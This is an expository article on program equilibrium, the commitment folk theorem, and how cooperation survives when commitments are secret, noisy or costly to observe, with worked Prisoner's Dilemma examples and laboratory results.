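# The observability objection to commitment folk theorems and program equilibrium

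## What do the two theorems prove, and what must be visible for them to hold?

Program equilibrium and the commitment folk theorem are game theory results about players who hand their move to a commitment device, such as a computer program or an agent under contract. The device follows a fixed rule, which can depend on the device the other player has chosen. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, proved such a result for computer programs, and Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, proved a more general one for devices of any kind. Under both theorems, self-interested players can cooperate in a game they play only once, where the textbook prediction is that they will not.

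The observability objection concerns a premise that both proofs share, that each device responds to the other device itself and does so without error. Commitments outside mathematics are often secret, vague, hard to check or easy to fake, and cooperation may fail under those conditions. How serious the objection is depends on exactly what information the devices need about each other. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues requires less than later summaries suggest.

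### The game

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, here with the following payoffs (player 1's comes first in each cell):

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting is better whatever the other player does, since it gives 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. Both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 5 instead of 1.

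A player's minmax payoff is the most that player can get when the other player tries to keep it as low as possible. In this game it is 1, because the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best reply is to defect too. An outcome is individually rational if it gives every player at least their minmax payoff. Mutual cooperation is individually rational, but the outcome with payoffs 6 and 0 is not, because the cooperator could have got 1 by defecting.

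A folk theorem is a result showing that every feasible, individually rational outcome can occur in some equilibrium. The classic folk theorems are about infinitely repeated games, in which players can punish a defection in later rounds. Commitment devices make punishment possible within a single play, because a device can react to a bad commitment before anyone has acted on it. Players in a repeated game observe past actions, but a one-shot game has none, so the punishment depends on the commitment itself being visible.

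### Programs that read each other

In Tennenholtz's program game, each player writes a program in an agreed language and submits it to a computer, which runs both. Each program can read the other's text as a file and compare it with its own. It then outputs its player's probabilities of cooperating and defecting. The language has no loops, so every program halts. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player gains by submitting a different one.

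His solution for the Prisoner's Dilemma is a one-line program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, the texts match and each player earns 5. If player 2 submits any other text, player 1's program defects, and player 2 earns 1 for defecting or 0 for cooperating. To earn 6, player 2 would have to defect while player 1 cooperates, which can't happen because any edit that makes player 2's program defect also makes the two texts differ.

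The same trick works for any number of players and any game. The general program stores a target strategy for each player and, for each possible deviator, the strategies that hold that deviator to their minmax payoff. If all the players' programs have the same text, it plays its target strategy. If one player's text differs, it plays its part in the punishment. The target gives every player at least their minmax payoff, so no one gains by deviating. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, so the theorem makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

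The copy-matching program is older than the 2004 paper. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013), Howard already saw its weakness, which is that a program with a few extra spaces counts as a different program. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld gives the example of two players with the same intention whose programs defect against each other because one wrote "cooperate if equal, else defect" and the other wrote "defect if different, else cooperate". Comparing behaviour instead of text does not solve this in general, since no algorithm can decide for all pairs of programs whether they behave alike.

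Later programs get around this in two ways, the first of which is proof search. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program that defects unless it finds a proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as the proof system proves only truths, this program never cooperates while the other defects. Its behavior against a copy of itself is harder to predict, because each program is looking for a proof about the result of the other's search. They asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, and around 95% guessed that neither program would find a proof and both would defect.

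In fact both cooperate once k is large enough. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If it had a short proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The proof system can verify this about the two programs, so by a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, the statement has a proof short enough for both programs to find. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the argument by machine in the proof language Lean. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists how large k has to be as an open problem.

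The other way is simulation. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain until some run takes the ε branch and cooperates, and every run above it copies that. An opponent that always defects gets 6 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, so it averages 1 + 5ε, which is far below 5 when ε is small. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) extends the idea to more than two players. It proves a folk theorem for programs that share a source of random numbers, and shows that without a shared source, simulation cannot reach every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Simulation also has a practical appeal because, as the paper notes, it may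 be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, but one can still run it.

Oesterheld also showed that the proof-searching and simulating programs cooperate with one another, whereas the copy-matcher defects against them all. These programs therefore avoid the copy-matcher's brittleness, at least in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but they still depend on visibility. A proof searcher needs the other program's true source code, and a simulator needs to run the actual program that will play.

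### Devices in place of programs

Kalai and colleagues start from the problem that conditional promises can fail to determine an outcome. If two retailers each advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Similarly, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, if one player commits to matching the other's action and the other commits to mismatching, no pair of actions fits both commitments. If both commit to matching, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit.

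Their remedy is to let a device respond only to the other player's *device*, never to the action that device ends up taking. An offer to meet any posted price is then unproblematic, because it refers to the number printed in the rival's advertisement. Formally, a device space consists of a set of devices for each player and a response function R, which can be any function from pairs of devices (d₁, d₂) to pairs of actions. The players choose their devices simultaneously, R determines their actions, and the payoffs follow as in the original game.

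The devices are also voluntary. For each action in the original game, a player has a neutral device that takes that action whatever the other player's device is, which amounts to playing without a commitment. The action stays private because the other player's devices respond in the same way to all of the first player's neutral devices. Those devices may therefore respond to a player's decision not to commit, but not to the action that player is about to take.

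A divorce serves as the worked example. Husband and wife face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which they can be cooperative or aggressive, and each may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers are cooperative when they face another flexible lawyer and aggressive towards everybody else. With the running payoffs, the wife earns:

| Her choice | He hires a flexible lawyer | He hires a tough lawyer | He goes alone, cooperative | He goes alone, aggressive |
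|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| **Alone, cooperative** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Alone, aggressive** | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The flexible lawyer does at least as well as any other choice in every column, and strictly better in the first. The same holds for the husband, so both hire flexible lawyers and get 5 each. The third column shows the effect of private play. Her flexible lawyer is aggressive even towards a husband who means to cooperate, because the lawyer cannot tell him from one who does not.

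Kalai and colleagues mention in a parenthesis that the lawyers know each other's types, and the equilibrium depends on this assumption. If a tough lawyer could pass for a flexible one, a player who hired him against a flexible lawyer would get 6 instead of 1, so hiring flexible lawyers on both sides would no longer be an equilibrium.

### How the general proof works

The theorem says that every finite two-player game has a voluntary device space whose equilibria yield all the individually rational payoffs that any joint plan can produce. A joint plan is a probability distribution over pairs of actions, as if a coin toss decided what both players do together. The Prisoner's Dilemma hardly needs such generality, since "both cooperate" involves no chance. The harder case is what the paper calls a game with fighting options:

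| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier: relinquish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend setter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter: relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The trend setter wants the styles to differ and the copier wants them to match, but whoever stays in while the other gives way gets 10. Each player can hold the other to 2 by choosing each style with probability one half. The fair and efficient arrangement is to toss a coin over who gives way, which gives each player an expected payoff of 5. This is hard to arrange because there is nobody to toss the coin, and because the punishment is random while a device in this model always outputs a definite action.

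The construction deals with both. A device is a triple (x, r, s): x encodes a joint plan, r is a number between 0 and 1, and s is a fall-back action. A special symbol ⊥ in place of x means "no commitment". The response function is then:

- if x₁ = x₂ and this is not ⊥, the devices carry out the plan, using the fractional part of r₁ + r₂ to settle any element of chance;
- in every other case, each device plays its own fall-back action.

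Each pair of actions gets a stretch of the interval from 0 to 1 whose length equals the pair's probability under the plan. The players' numbers are added, and the fractional part of the sum determines which pair they play. For example, the lower half could stand for "trend setter plays A, copier relinquishes" and the upper half for "trend setter relinquishes, copier plays A". If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, and its fractional part, 0.3, is in the lower half, so the copier relinquishes.

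In equilibrium both players name the same plan, draw their numbers uniformly at random, and draw their fall-back actions from the mixture that holds the opponent to the minmax payoff. Now try to beat this:

- Picking a special number achieves nothing. When the other number is uniform, so is the fractional part of the sum, whatever one adds to it. Neither player can tilt the lottery, and game theorists accordingly speak of a jointly controlled lottery.
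- Naming another plan, or declining to commit, triggers the fall-backs. The opponent's fall-back comes from the punishing mixture, so the deviator gets at most 2.
- A different fall-back action, with the plan left alone, never comes into play.

In the running Prisoner's Dilemma example, the plan is "both cooperate", the numbers have no effect, and both fall-backs are "defect". A player who departs from the plan gets at most 1 instead of 5.

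Tennenholtz's theorem does not support payoffs of 5 each in the game with fighting options. His programs may output probabilities, but each one randomises on its own, and he considers only equilibria in which each player submits one definite program, so nothing coordinates who gives way. Kalai and colleagues put the best equal payoffs at 3⅛ each, which the players get if each stays in with probability 5/8, split evenly between the styles. Both then stay in with probability 25/64 and average 2 each. With probability 30/64 exactly one gives way and the other takes 10. With probability 9/64 both give way and neither gets anything.

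An asymmetric arrangement does slightly better, giving each player about 3.14. The trend setter plays A with probability 0.59, the copier plays B with probability 0.67, and both otherwise relinquish. This barely narrows the gap to 5. The gap comes from randomising separately, not from limited visibility, since each of Tennenholtz's programs can read the other's full text.

### What the devices have to see

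The response function checks whether the plans in the two players' devices are the same and, if they are, adds the devices' two numbers. It never uses the other player's fall-back action.

The fall-back has to stay private. If the copier had drawn style A as a punishment and the trend setter's device could read this, the device would play style B and the trend setter would get 3, so the punishment would no longer hold the trend setter to 2. Kalai and colleagues exclude such devices from the space. They also mention an alternative, in which a player's device punishes any opposing device that conditions on that player's punishing action. The numbers need some secrecy too, but only while the players are choosing. The paper describes a cryptographic way to provide this for a contract that depends on whether two secret values match. Each player publishes a large number that is the product of either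 two or three primes. Nobody else can work out which, and the player can reveal the factors once both have committed.

Later papers tend to describe a stronger requirement than this. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) object that the mechanism requires agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Critch and colleagues likewise describe the devices as reading each other's source code. Programs that search for proofs do need to read source code, but the construction behind the commitment folk theorem needs much less information. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each device only needs to check whether the other player has committed to the same plan. Kalai and colleagues give the comparable example of an estate agent who checks that the buyer and seller have signed the same contract.

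The observability assumption is that a commitment device can respond to the other device itself, without error or cost. For the commitment folk theorem, this means that the comparison of plans never reports a false match or misses a true one, is free, and finishes before either device acts. The plans must also match exactly, as in text matching. If one plan gives the trend setter the prize with probability 0.501 and the other with probability 0.5, they do not match, and both players fall back to punishment.

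The assumption also requires a device that passes the comparison to carry out the plan, though the model never states this as a condition. Every such device in this space does so, because R executes the plan for both players as soon as the plans match. The space contains no device that names the plan and then does something else, so the proof doesn't have to explain how anyone would catch one. In Tennenholtz's game, the shared computer ensures the same thing by comparing the texts and then running exactly those texts.

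Both models leave out what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations. A player has these if, for any program the player might submit, there is another that looks the same to the opponent's program and takes whatever action the player prefers. In the running example, a single program that looks like the copy-matcher but defects would raise the payoff for cheating from 1 to 6. Kalai and colleagues raise the question of devices that are not fully observable in their closing remarks but do not pursue it.

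## What goes wrong when a commitment cannot be seen clearly?

Kalai and colleagues cite two conflicting conclusions about commitments that others cannot fully observe. Both come from research on delegation, where a player hires an agent to play the game. One is that a contract outsiders cannot see leaves the game's equilibria unchanged, and the other is that it can change the payoffs drastically. Block and Levine (2016), in *A folk theorem with codes of conduct and communication*, state the objection more bluntly. They write that without the observability assumption, the equilibrium construction in the models of Tennenholtz and of Kalai and colleagues "breaks down". They then prove folk theorems of their own under a weaker assumption.

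How much goes wrong depends on why the commitment cannot be seen clearly. It may be secret, a fake may look just like it, the observer may misread it, or observing it may take effort or resources.

### Secret commitments

Suppose the lawyers in the divorce example cannot tell each other's type. The wife's lawyer then behaves the same way whichever lawyer the husband hires, so the husband does better with a tough one. The wife reasons the same way, so both hire tough lawyers and each gets a payoff of 1.

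Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, reached the same conclusion for employment contracts in general. Contracts that outsiders cannot observe do not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes of a game, provided two things are common knowledge: that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent, and that the agent and the employer have the same preferences over income and effort. (Kalai and colleagues credit the argument to Katz and Shapiro, but the paper in their reference list, Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985), is about products that become more useful as more people use them.)

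Katz added that these conditions typically fail. Employers write contracts to motivate agents and share risk with them, and Katz showed that such terms can also commit the agent as a side effect. Suppose a firm knows that its rivals pay their sales staff by volume. It can expect those staff to compete hard for market share, even if it hasn't read their contracts.

Fershtman and Kalai (1997), in *Unobserved Delegation*, describe other situations in which hidden delegation benefits the player who delegates. The benefit depends on whether the agent gets instructions or incentives, whether the game may be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the contract. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as one about perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than Nash equilibrium and rules out threats a player would not carry out.

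A commitment can work even when it is secret, as a simple bargaining game shows. Ann offers Bob a share of 10, and if he refuses, neither gets anything. Bob would accept any positive offer, so a threat to refuse less than 5 is empty. Now let him send an agent with binding instructions to refuse less than 5. If Ann expects these instructions, she offers 5 even though she can't see them, and Bob has no reason to change them because the agent never has to refuse. But she could just as well expect an agent who accepts 1, and Bob has no way to show her otherwise. Katz's result still holds here, since an even split was already a Nash equilibrium, though it rested on an empty threat that the agent makes credible.

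None of this sustains cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The players act simultaneously, so a hidden agent has no later threat to make credible. A device that defects earns 1 more than a device that cooperates, whatever a player expects of the other's hidden device.

### Devices that look alike

Secrecy is an extreme case. More often a player can learn something about the other's device, but not enough to tell it from a fake. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about the other program instead of its code. The belief is a probability distribution over the programs the other player might have submitted that depends on the one actually submitted. Two programs are indistinguishable if they produce the same belief.

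Stated exactly, player 1 has undetectable deviations if, for every program π that player 1 might submit, every belief μ that player 1's program might receive, and every action x, there is a program ρ such that:

- player 2's program receives the same belief about ρ as about π;
- ρ plays x when it receives μ.

The theorem says that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that each player submits one definite program instead of choosing at random.) The proof is short:

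1. Take any pure program equilibrium (π₁, π₂), and let a₁ and a₂ be the resulting actions. Let μ be the belief that π₁ receives about π₂.
2. Let x be player 1's best reply to a₂. By the definition, some program ρ looks the same as π₁ to player 2's program and plays x on receiving μ.
3. Replace π₁ with ρ. Program π₂ receives the same belief as before, so it still plays a₂. Program ρ receives μ, because π₂ has not changed, so it plays x.
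4. Player 1 now earns the most that anyone can earn against a₂. But π₁ was an equilibrium choice, so the switch cannot be an improvement, and a₁ must already have been a best reply to a₂.
5. The same argument applies to player 2. Each action is a best reply to the other, which makes (a₁, a₂) a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

Conversely, players can reproduce any pure Nash equilibrium by submitting programs that play its actions whatever belief they receive.

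In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation fails at step 4. A player who swaps the cooperating program for a disguised defector gets 6 instead of 5, so mutual defection is the only pure equilibrium outcome. The proof applies to each player separately, so even if only player 1 has undetectable deviations, player 1 defects in every pure equilibrium. Player 2 then gets 0 by cooperating and can guarantee 1 by defecting, so player 2 also defects.

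The definition is strict because, for every program and every action, it requires a program that looks the same and takes that action. Each group of indistinguishable programs must therefore contain at least as many programs as there are actions. With two actions and 100 programs, there can be at most 50 such groups. When every program looks different, as in Tennenholtz's game, no player has undetectable deviations. However, a single defecting program that looks like the copy-matcher is enough to undo cooperation between copy-matchers, even if every other program looks unique.

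If player 2 can only test player 1's program on a set of inputs, and cannot read it, player 1 can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters cheating only if the program cannot distinguish the real interaction from a test.

The theorem does not cover mixed equilibria, in which players choose their programs at random. When the opponent randomizes, player 1's program may receive any of several beliefs, and the definition only guarantees a disguised program that plays the desired action in response to one of them. The difference between pure and mixed equilibria matters even more when the observer can see the commitment but sometimes misreads it.

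### A small chance of error

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, studied an ordinary, unconditional commitment. A leader chooses an action, and a follower observes it with a small chance of error before choosing hers. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, gives the payoffs of Bagwell's example. It can stand for a market in which two firms choose how much to produce, with the leader's payoff first in each cell:

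| | Follower: small | Follower: medium |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: large** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader: medium** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the firms choose simultaneously, medium is the leader's best choice whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is also medium, and each gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the choice perfectly, the leader should choose large, because the follower's best reply is then small and the leader gets 5. Economists call this the Stackelberg outcome, after the economist who analysed it in 1934.

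Now suppose the follower receives a wrong report one time in a hundred. If the leader always chooses large in equilibrium, the follower expects this, so when she receives a report of "medium" she concludes that it is wrong and still chooses small. The leader can then get 6 by switching to medium, so always choosing large is not an equilibrium strategy. If the leader always chooses medium, the follower ignores any report of "large" for the same reason, and neither firm gains by changing. The only pure equilibrium is therefore the one with 4 each, as if the leader had not moved first. The argument does not depend on the size of the error rate, so a rate of one in a million would have the same effect.

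If the follower took the reports at face value, the leader would want to commit to large, which would bring an average of 4.98, compared with 4.02 for medium. The leader loses this advantage because a follower who is already certain of the leader's choice has no reason to use the report.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on considering only pure equilibria. Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. In the example, the leader chooses large with probability 0.99 and medium with probability 0.01. A report of "medium" is equally likely to be true or false, because correct and mistaken reports of "medium" each occur with probability 0.0099. This leaves the follower indifferent after that report, and she chooses small with probability 0.49, which makes the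 leader indifferent too. After a report of "large" she always chooses small. The leader averages 4.99, almost the full value of the commitment. Turocy's calculations show that a high-commitment equilibrium exists as long as the report is right at least three-quarters of the time.

The noisy game has one equilibrium that preserves the advantage and another that eliminates it, and theorists disagree about which to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection picks the mixed equilibrium, which preserves the advantage. Oechssler and Schlag (1997), in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, studied populations of players who gradually adjust their behaviour. Under all but one of the adjustment processes they studied, play can settle on the equilibrium that eliminates the advantage, and often only there. The exception relies on assumptions about the players' information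 that Oechssler and Schlag call "somewhat unrealistic".

*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that for typical payoffs, even with many players, at least one outcome of perfect observation approximately survives when there is a little noise. But *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment* (Bhaskar, 2009) describes a case where mixed strategies do not help. In it, the leader must first buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price.

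Oechssler and Schlag cite a 1996 result by Adolph that commitment regains its advantage even without deliberate mixing if players also make mistakes in carrying out their choices. In the example, suppose the leader means to choose large but chooses medium by mistake 2% of the time. A report of "medium" is then about twice as likely to be true as false, so the follower should act on it, and the leader should aim for large.

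### What people do in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, had 120 economics students at Humboldt University play a similar game for money. The leader earned 4.80 Deutschmarks in the Stackelberg outcome and 3.20 in the equilibrium without commitment. A third of the students played each of three versions, in which the report to the follower was right 100%, 99% or 90% of the time. In the noisy versions, the leader put the decision in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true or false choice on the outside. The follower decided before opening the envelope. Everyone played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice.

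The table gives the number of leaders, out of 20, who chose the Stackelberg action:

| Round | Always right | 99% right | 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

Bagwell's pure equilibrium predicts that the numbers in the last two columns will fall towards zero, but they rise. Only the first round with 90% accuracy looks like his prediction. Huck and Müller then ran ten rounds at 90% accuracy with another 22 students. Three of the 11 leaders chose the Stackelberg action in the first round, and nine did in each of the last three rounds. The slight decline in the version without noise may be due to boredom, since some students seemed to change their choices just for variety.

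The followers' behaviour explains why. In the noisy versions, followers who saw a report of the Stackelberg action gave the pure equilibrium's predicted reply in only 16 of 212 cases. They mostly treated the report as true, and the leaders learned to rely on this. The published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), likewise finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

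It is less clear that the students were playing van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium. The leaders' choices in the final rounds fit it, but followers rarely saw a report of the other action, so there is little data on the reply that is supposed to keep leaders indifferent. The results would be much the same if followers believed the reports they saw.

### Paying to look

*The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, including common models of competition in quantities and prices, even a small cost of accurately observing the leader reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the follower could not observe the leader at all. The logic resembles Bagwell's. A follower who is certain what the leader will do learns nothing by looking, so she doesn't pay to look, and the leader then has no reason to keep the commitment.

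The two-action game above is less fragile. Suppose that looking accurately lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01. There is still an equilibrium in which the leader chooses large with probability 0.99, while the follower looks half the time and otherwise chooses small without looking. Large always gives the leader 5. Medium gives the leader 4 if the follower looks and 6 if she doesn't, which also averages 5. The follower is indifferent too. Looking raises her payoff by 1 when the leader has chosen medium, which happens 1% of the time, so her expected gain equals the 0.01 she loses by looking.

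Morgan and Várdy also found that the value of commitment returns if players are not fully rational. They modeled this with concepts such as quantal-response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but not always. The leader's choice is then never completely predictable, so the follower has a reason to look, as with the slips in Adolph's result.

### Readers that cannot ignore the report

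Bagwell's follower decides what to do after the report arrives and is free to ignore it, whereas a conditional device's response is fixed in advance. In Block and Levine's model, for example, players first choose their rules, then receive signals about each other's rules, and then act as their own rules prescribe. This difference suggests that Bagwell's result does not carry over to such devices, though that is an inference from how the models work.

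Suppose that both players in the running Prisoner's Dilemma submit the copy-matching program, but each program independently misreads the other one time in a hundred. Each player then averages 4.96. A player who instead submits a program that always defects gets 1 when the other program detects the difference and 6 when it doesn't, for an average of 1.05. Cooperation therefore remains a pure equilibrium. Each player is certain that the other has submitted a copy-matcher, just as Bagwell's follower is certain of the leader's choice. But neither player can use this certainty to correct a misreading, because the programs already determine the response to it.

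The owners would not want to overrule their programs anyway, since defecting after a false alarm earns 6 instead of 5 if the other program cooperates. In games where punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff, an owner might prefer a program that ignores alarms. But in Bagwell's game the leader has already moved and cannot react to how the follower treats the report, while a program can react because the other program's treatment of reports is part of the text it checks. An owner who removed the punishment, or removed the inspection step to save the resources it uses, would probably trigger the other program's punishment.

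This protection lasts only while the devices are binding. If an owner can override the device after the report arrives, the reader is again free to choose its response, and Bagwell's argument applies. Binding the reader also doesn't protect against imitation, because a copy-matcher that receives the same information about a disguised defector as about a true copy has to cooperate with both.

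## How much must players see for cooperation to survive?

Copy-matching programs can sustain cooperation even if they misread each other one time in a hundred, provided their owners cannot override them. Cooperation would also survive much higher error rates, and Block and Levine (2015) calculated the limit in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games*, using the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as the running example.

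### How accurate the signal must be

In their model, each player chooses a code of conduct and commits to following their own part of it. The code specifies how every player should play after each signal that player might receive. It covers everyone because players often have different roles. A buyer and a seller act differently, but they can hold the same code if they agree on what buyers and sellers should do.

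Each player then privately receives a signal, either "same code" or "different code". If the codes are the same, each player receives "different" with probability p, the false-alarm rate. If the codes differ, each receives "different" with probability q, the detection rate. The two signals are independent. Even if one player ignores the signals and always defects, the other still receives a signal, so nobody can opt out of being observed.

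Take the code "cooperate after 'same', defect after 'different'". If both players adopt it, player 1's payoffs are:

| False alarms | Probability | Player 1's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | (1 − p)² | 5 |
| Player 1 only | p(1 − p) | 6 |
| Player 2 only | p(1 − p) | 0 |
| Both players | p² | 1 |

The average is 5 − 4p. A player who always defects instead gets 6 if the other player's signal misses the deviation and 1 if it doesn't, which averages 6 − 5q. No other deviation does better, because defecting is the best reply to either action. The code is therefore an equilibrium when 5 − 4p ≥ 6 − 5q, or

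q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5.

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1, the detection rate must be at least 0.28, and each player averages 4.6. Cooperation can thus survive a signal that misses 72% of deviators. The condition is equivalent to 1 − q ≤ 4/5 × (1 − p), which means a deviator's chance of passing as honest must be at most four-fifths of an honest player's.

For other payoffs, let T be the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection and S the lone cooperator's payoff. The condition becomes

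(1 − p)²R + p(1 − p)(T + S) + p²P ≥ (1 − q)T + qP.

Without false alarms this reduces to q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The same fraction appears in infinitely repeated games. Suppose players weight each round by a discount factor δ relative to the one before, and retaliate forever after a defection. A defector gets T once and P afterward, for a weighted average of (1 − δ)T + δP, so cooperation pays when δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). A 20% chance of detection before a single game is therefore as good a deterrent as permanent retaliation against someone with a discount factor of 0.2. The threshold rises with the temptation to cheat. If a lone defector got 20 instead of 6, it would go from 0.2 to 15/19, or about 0.79.

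Cooperation also depends on what players do when they learn nothing. In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk*, Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010) studied players who talk before the game. Each correctly learns the other's strategy with probability a and otherwise learns nothing. Their "nice" strategy is to cooperate only on learning that the other player is nice too. With the running payoffs, two nice players average 1 + 4a each and a deviator gets at most 1, so some cooperation survives however small a is. A more trusting strategy, cooperating unless one learns of a deviation, would give each player 5 but deter cheating only if a is at least 0.2. When a is 0.3, players get 5 each with the trusting strategy and 2.2 with the nice one. When a is 0.1, only the nice strategy works, and players get 1.4 each.

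A television game suggests that people can read each other a little. Two contestants talked for several minutes and then each chose whether to cooperate over a pot of money. Two cooperators split it, a lone defector took everything, and two defectors got nothing. In data that Bachi and colleagues cite, players cooperated 42% of the time, and both cooperated in 21% of games, compared with the 17.64% expected if their choices were unrelated. Cooperators therefore met another cooperator 50% of the time, while defectors met one 36% of the time. That difference was too small to make cooperation pay, since cooperators took home 25% of the pot on average and defectors 36%.

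### Repeated games

If the players meet more than once, cooperation can survive with much rarer detection. Without signals, standard theory predicts that they will defect throughout a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players defect in it. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens earlier, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

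Suppose there are N rounds, at least two, and no false alarms. Block and Levine consider a code under which a player who receives "different" defects in every round. A player who receives "same" cooperates until the other defects, and defects from then on. The best deviation is to cooperate until the last round and then defect:

- If the other player's signal misses it, the deviator gets 5N + 1, which is 1 more than by following the code.
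- If the signal detects it, the deviator gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round. The total is N − 1, which is 4N + 1 less than by following the code.

The code is an equilibrium when q(4N + 1) ≥ 1 − q, or q ≥ 1/(4N + 2). The detection rate must be at least 10% for two rounds, about 2.4% for ten and about 0.25% for a hundred. Rare detection is enough because retaliation already deters defection in every round but the last. The signal only has to deter a last-round gain of 1, and a player who deviates risks losing the benefits of cooperation in the whole game. Signals and repetition therefore complement each other. An earlier version of *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games* (Block and Levine 2012) made the same point.

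False alarms weaken this code because a single one ruins the entire game. With p = 0.1, at least one player receives a false alarm 19% of the time. In a long game, the average payoff falls to about 4.24 per round, and the detection rate must be at least 0.19 however many rounds there are.

Block and Levine's main theorem avoids this by using small punishments. It concerns repeated games with private monitoring, in which each player has only private, noisy evidence of what the others did. Exact equilibria of these games tend to require players to be precisely indifferent between actions, and Block and Levine doubt that real people can be. Approximate equilibria, where nobody can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating, are simpler, but they don't explain why players would pass up the tiny gain.

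The reason is that players receive signals about each other's codes of conduct. For each player, the code includes a second approximate equilibrium that is slightly worse for that player, and everyone may switch to it if a signal suggests that player has deviated. For example, if deviating gains a player 0.001 and punishment lowers the player's payoff by 0.1, a signal that makes punishment 2 percentage points more likely is enough to deter deviation, because the expected loss of 0.002 exceeds the gain. False alarms do little harm because the punishments are small.

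Under the theorem, sufficiently patient players can get as close as they like to a wide range of payoffs in an exact equilibrium if every deviation makes an incriminating signal more likely by some fixed amount, however small. With more than two players, they must also be able to pass on information through their actions even if one of them tries to prevent it. Block and Levine call the result "folk-like" because it may not reach every individually rational payoff. Its punishments hold down all players' payoffs at once, and someone must be able to notice any profitable deviation from the agreed actions.

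### More than two players

In a large group, few people will know much about any one member's code. Block and Levine (2016) address this with a theorem in which signals about players' code are perfect but not everyone receives them. If at least two others observe each player's code and everyone can send public messages before acting, any individually rational payoffs that the players' strategies can produce are possible in equilibrium.

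One witness may not be enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose only Bob can see Ann's code. Ann breaks the rule and accuses Bob, while Bob accuses Ann. The rest of the group can't tell who is lying and may be unable to punish both. If Carol can also see Ann's code, two people accuse Ann and only one accuses Bob, so the group punishes Ann. The 2012 version shows that one witness is enough if everyone knows that Bob can see Ann's code and she can't see his, because the group can then ignore her accusation.

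Sending a message doesn't lower a player's payoff, and nobody verifies the messages, so witnesses need a reason to tell the truth. They have one because their code also specifies what to report. A player who plans to keep quiet about a deviation has chosen a different code, and that player's own witnesses can see this. The theorem covers only one deviator at a time, so it does not rule out two witnesses conspiring to frame someone.

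### What players need to see

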